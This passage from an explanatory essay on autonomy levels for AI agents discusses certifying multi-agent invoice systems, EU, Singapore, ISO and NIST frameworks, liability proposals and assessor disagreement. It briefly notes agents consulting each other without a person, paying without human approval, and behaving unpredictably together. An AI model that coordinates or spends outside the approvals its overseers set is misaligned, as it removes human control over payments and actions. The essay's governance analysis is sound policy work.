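Lower levels wouldn't solve this, because five level 2 agents could consult each other without involving a person. The orchestrator's certificate would help only if it counted payments made by its worker agents as the orchestrator's own actions and required a human to approve them.

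Renewal is also harder in a team, because each agent is part of the others' environment. If the company replaces the fraud agent, the orchestrator no longer works under the conditions in which the issuer tested it. A strict reading of the renewal rule could require the company to renew all five certificates after one replacement, while a loose reading would leave certificates that describe a system the company no longer runs.

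IMDA warns that agents working together can behave in ways that nobody could predict by testing each one individually, as OpenAI's agents did on their message board. In its more ordinary example, a customer-support agent offers refunds to settle complaints quickly and a revenue agent blocks the refunds, so the two conflict even if both stay within their levels.

Car levels have a similar limit. *From driving automation systems to autonomous vehicles* (2021) explains that they apply only to certain driving systems within a vehicle, not to the whole vehicle, as is commonly believed. A useful certificate for the invoice workflow would therefore have to cover all the agents and their tools together. It would list the actions that need a human's approval and the changes that require a new test.

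### Laws and standards

The EU AI Act (2024) defines AI systems as "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" but doesn't number the levels or base its main duties on them. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief by Soder and colleagues, explains that the Act uses capability to identify the general-purpose models with the greatest risks, and area of use to identify other high-risk systems, such as those for hiring. An agent that ranks job applicants can therefore be high-risk even if a person makes every decision, while an agent that pays invoices unsupervised probably isn't.

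For high-risk systems, the Act requires human oversight to suit the system's risks, context and "level of autonomy". The Act doesn't define a set of levels, so someone has to judge how much oversight each system needs.

Singapore's framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. The framework adapts Feng and colleagues' roles into four degrees of human involvement, from a person who approves every action to one who only observes. IMDA lists autonomy as one of ten risk factors, along with access to sensitive data, reversibility and system complexity. It recommends human approval for particular kinds of action, such as payments and permanent deletions, rather than for all agents above a certain level.

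The international standard ISO/IEC 22989 defines terms to support communication and the development of other standards (ISO/IEC, 2022). *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) takes from it six degrees of automation, from none to full. Under "conditional automation", an external agent stands ready to take over. According to the paper, that agent can be a program or a person, so a buyer who reads the term in a contract can't assume that a human is standing by.

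The assessment catalogue *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) comes closer to attaching a duty to levels. Developers must choose one of four autonomy levels for their application and explain why it is appropriate. The explanation matters because the same level can include both robot vacuum cleaners and high-frequency trading.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is planning sets of security controls for different kinds of AI system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists one set for single agents and another for multi-agent systems, but no autonomy levels. The same invoice job would therefore need different controls with one agent than with five. This makes some sense, since messages between agents give an attacker more to interfere with. NIST is also working on how agents identify themselves and prove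 what they are authorised to do, which matters because a certificate would be of little use if another agent could present it. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) is part of a series on this subject.

### Who pays for a mistake

Interface proposes that courts use levels to decide who is liable for the harm an agent causes. It bases the proposal on British law on self-driving cars. While an approved car is driving itself, the person in charge is not criminally liable for how it drives, and the manufacturer or software developer is responsible instead. An insurer compensates the victim promptly and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible.

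Interface proposes five levels for AI agents, based on how general an agent's tasks are, who controls when and how it acts, and what it can access. Users would bear most of the liability at the lower levels, and developers would bear more as the levels rise. At level 5, courts might apply strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm even if it took reasonable care.

One argument for this is that it rewards developers for building in controls. If developers face more liability for a level 5 agent, they may prefer to sell one that asks before it spends money. Interface would still require users to take care in choosing and overseeing an agent, because people might deploy very autonomous agents carelessly if they were released from all liability.

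The proposal is least clear about when liability shifts from users to developers. According to the brief's summary, responsibility begins to move to developers at level 3, but a later passage includes level 3 among the levels where the user is in charge. The brief lists approval for financial transactions, which the invoice system requires for large payments, as a feature of agents at "Level 3 or 4". The company and the developer could each cite the brief to argue that the other should pay.

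A level would also help a court less than logs would, because it describes a system and the court has to judge a specific event. If the invoice system sent €800 to a criminal, the court would want to know who set the €10,000 limit, whether the developer had warned about fraud, and why the fraud agent found nothing wrong. Interface recommends logging too, and accepts that researchers still have to work out how to assign levels in practice. When it published the brief in April 2025, self-driving cars were not yet in use on British roads under the new law, so there was little evidence of how well even the original model worked.

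### Levels as a convention

Level scales can be useful even if they don't measure anything precisely. In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis analysed how people solve problems that mainly require matching choices. For example, it doesn't matter much whether a country drives on the left or the right, as long as everyone there uses the same side. Neither side is the true one, but people can judge the rule by whether it prevents crashes.

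Likewise, ExxonMobil's engineers, lawyers and risk advisers only need to expect the same thing when someone writes "A3", without having to prove that it is a natural category. Zheng and colleagues say that their informal names for the levels have worked well for communication, though they give no data. NIST (2026) says its draft taxonomy of attacks on AI agents is also meant to establish a common language.

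This defence answers several objections to levels. If "A3" means only that a supervisor approves actions or can reverse them, it doesn't matter that nobody has shown A3 systems to perform better than A2 systems, or that the distance between the two is unknown. The boundaries can also be arbitrary. A voting age of 18 works because nearly everyone can prove their age with a birth certificate, even though people don't suddenly become wiser at 18.

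A convention has to be shared, however, and its terms shouldn't mislead newcomers. A September 2026 executive order requires US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", and NIST renamed its security project accordingly. An authority can evidently make a term standard within weeks. But the project also covers ordinary predictive software, so a program that forecasts next month's invoices is now a "Super Intelligence" system, and an outsider could badly overestimate what it can do.

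Researchers could test whether a scale helps buyers and suppliers agree on what a system will do. They could give buyers and suppliers either the system's level or a plain description of the same length, then ask them what the system would do with a €12,000 invoice. If the level is a good convention, buyers' and suppliers' answers should match more often with the level than with the description. Nobody appears to have published such a test for AI agents.

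### When assessors disagree

The defence fails when a level triggers a duty, a permission or a purchase and assessors disagree about the level. Two engineers in a planning meeting who can't agree whether a system is at level 3 or 4 can describe what it does instead. But if level 4 makes the developer liable, who pays depends on how that disagreement is resolved.

The ratings from ZGCM-1's developers show how large this problem could be. Seven of the nine put model evaluation at L4 and two put it lower. If a duty began at L4, 14 of the 36 possible pairs of raters (39%) would disagree about whether it applied, whereas a disagreement between L1 and L3 wouldn't affect it. Anyone who attaches a duty to a level should therefore measure agreement at the boundary that triggers it, because a figure for the whole scale could hide disagreement there.

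Developers would also have conflicting reasons to seek a high or low level. A high level would help them sell an agent as able to work alone, while a low level would help them in court by leaving more of the liability with the user. If there were several certifiers, a developer could keep applying until one agreed. If three certifiers each had a 30% chance of accepting a doubtful case and decided independently, the developer would have a 66% chance of getting the certificate.

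A government could appoint one assessor whose decisions about levels are final. That would end each dispute, but an inconsistent assessor might still give two similar systems different levels.

Buyers can face the same difficulty. A hospital might order a "level 4" invoice system expecting its staff to approve large payments, but receive one in which the orchestrator approves them. The hospital and the supplier could both defend their readings, because Feng and colleagues allow the user to be an agent. The law firm Pillsbury expects US agent standards to influence procurement requirements, so vague terms in a standard could end up in many contracts.

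More specific criteria would prevent some disputes. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) gives each of its levels a condition that an assessor can verify. At level 2, for example, a system may only recommend actions from a fixed catalogue and must log every recommendation, and a person decides whether to carry it out. An assessor can check the catalogue and the log. At level 3, the system may carry out actions of low or moderate "criticality" by itself, but assessors could disagree about which actions those are.

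A contract or law can also regulate an action directly, without referring to levels. For example, the rule "A named employee must approve every payment above €10,000" applies whether a company uses one agent or fifty, and an auditor can check compliance by comparing the approvals with the bank statement.
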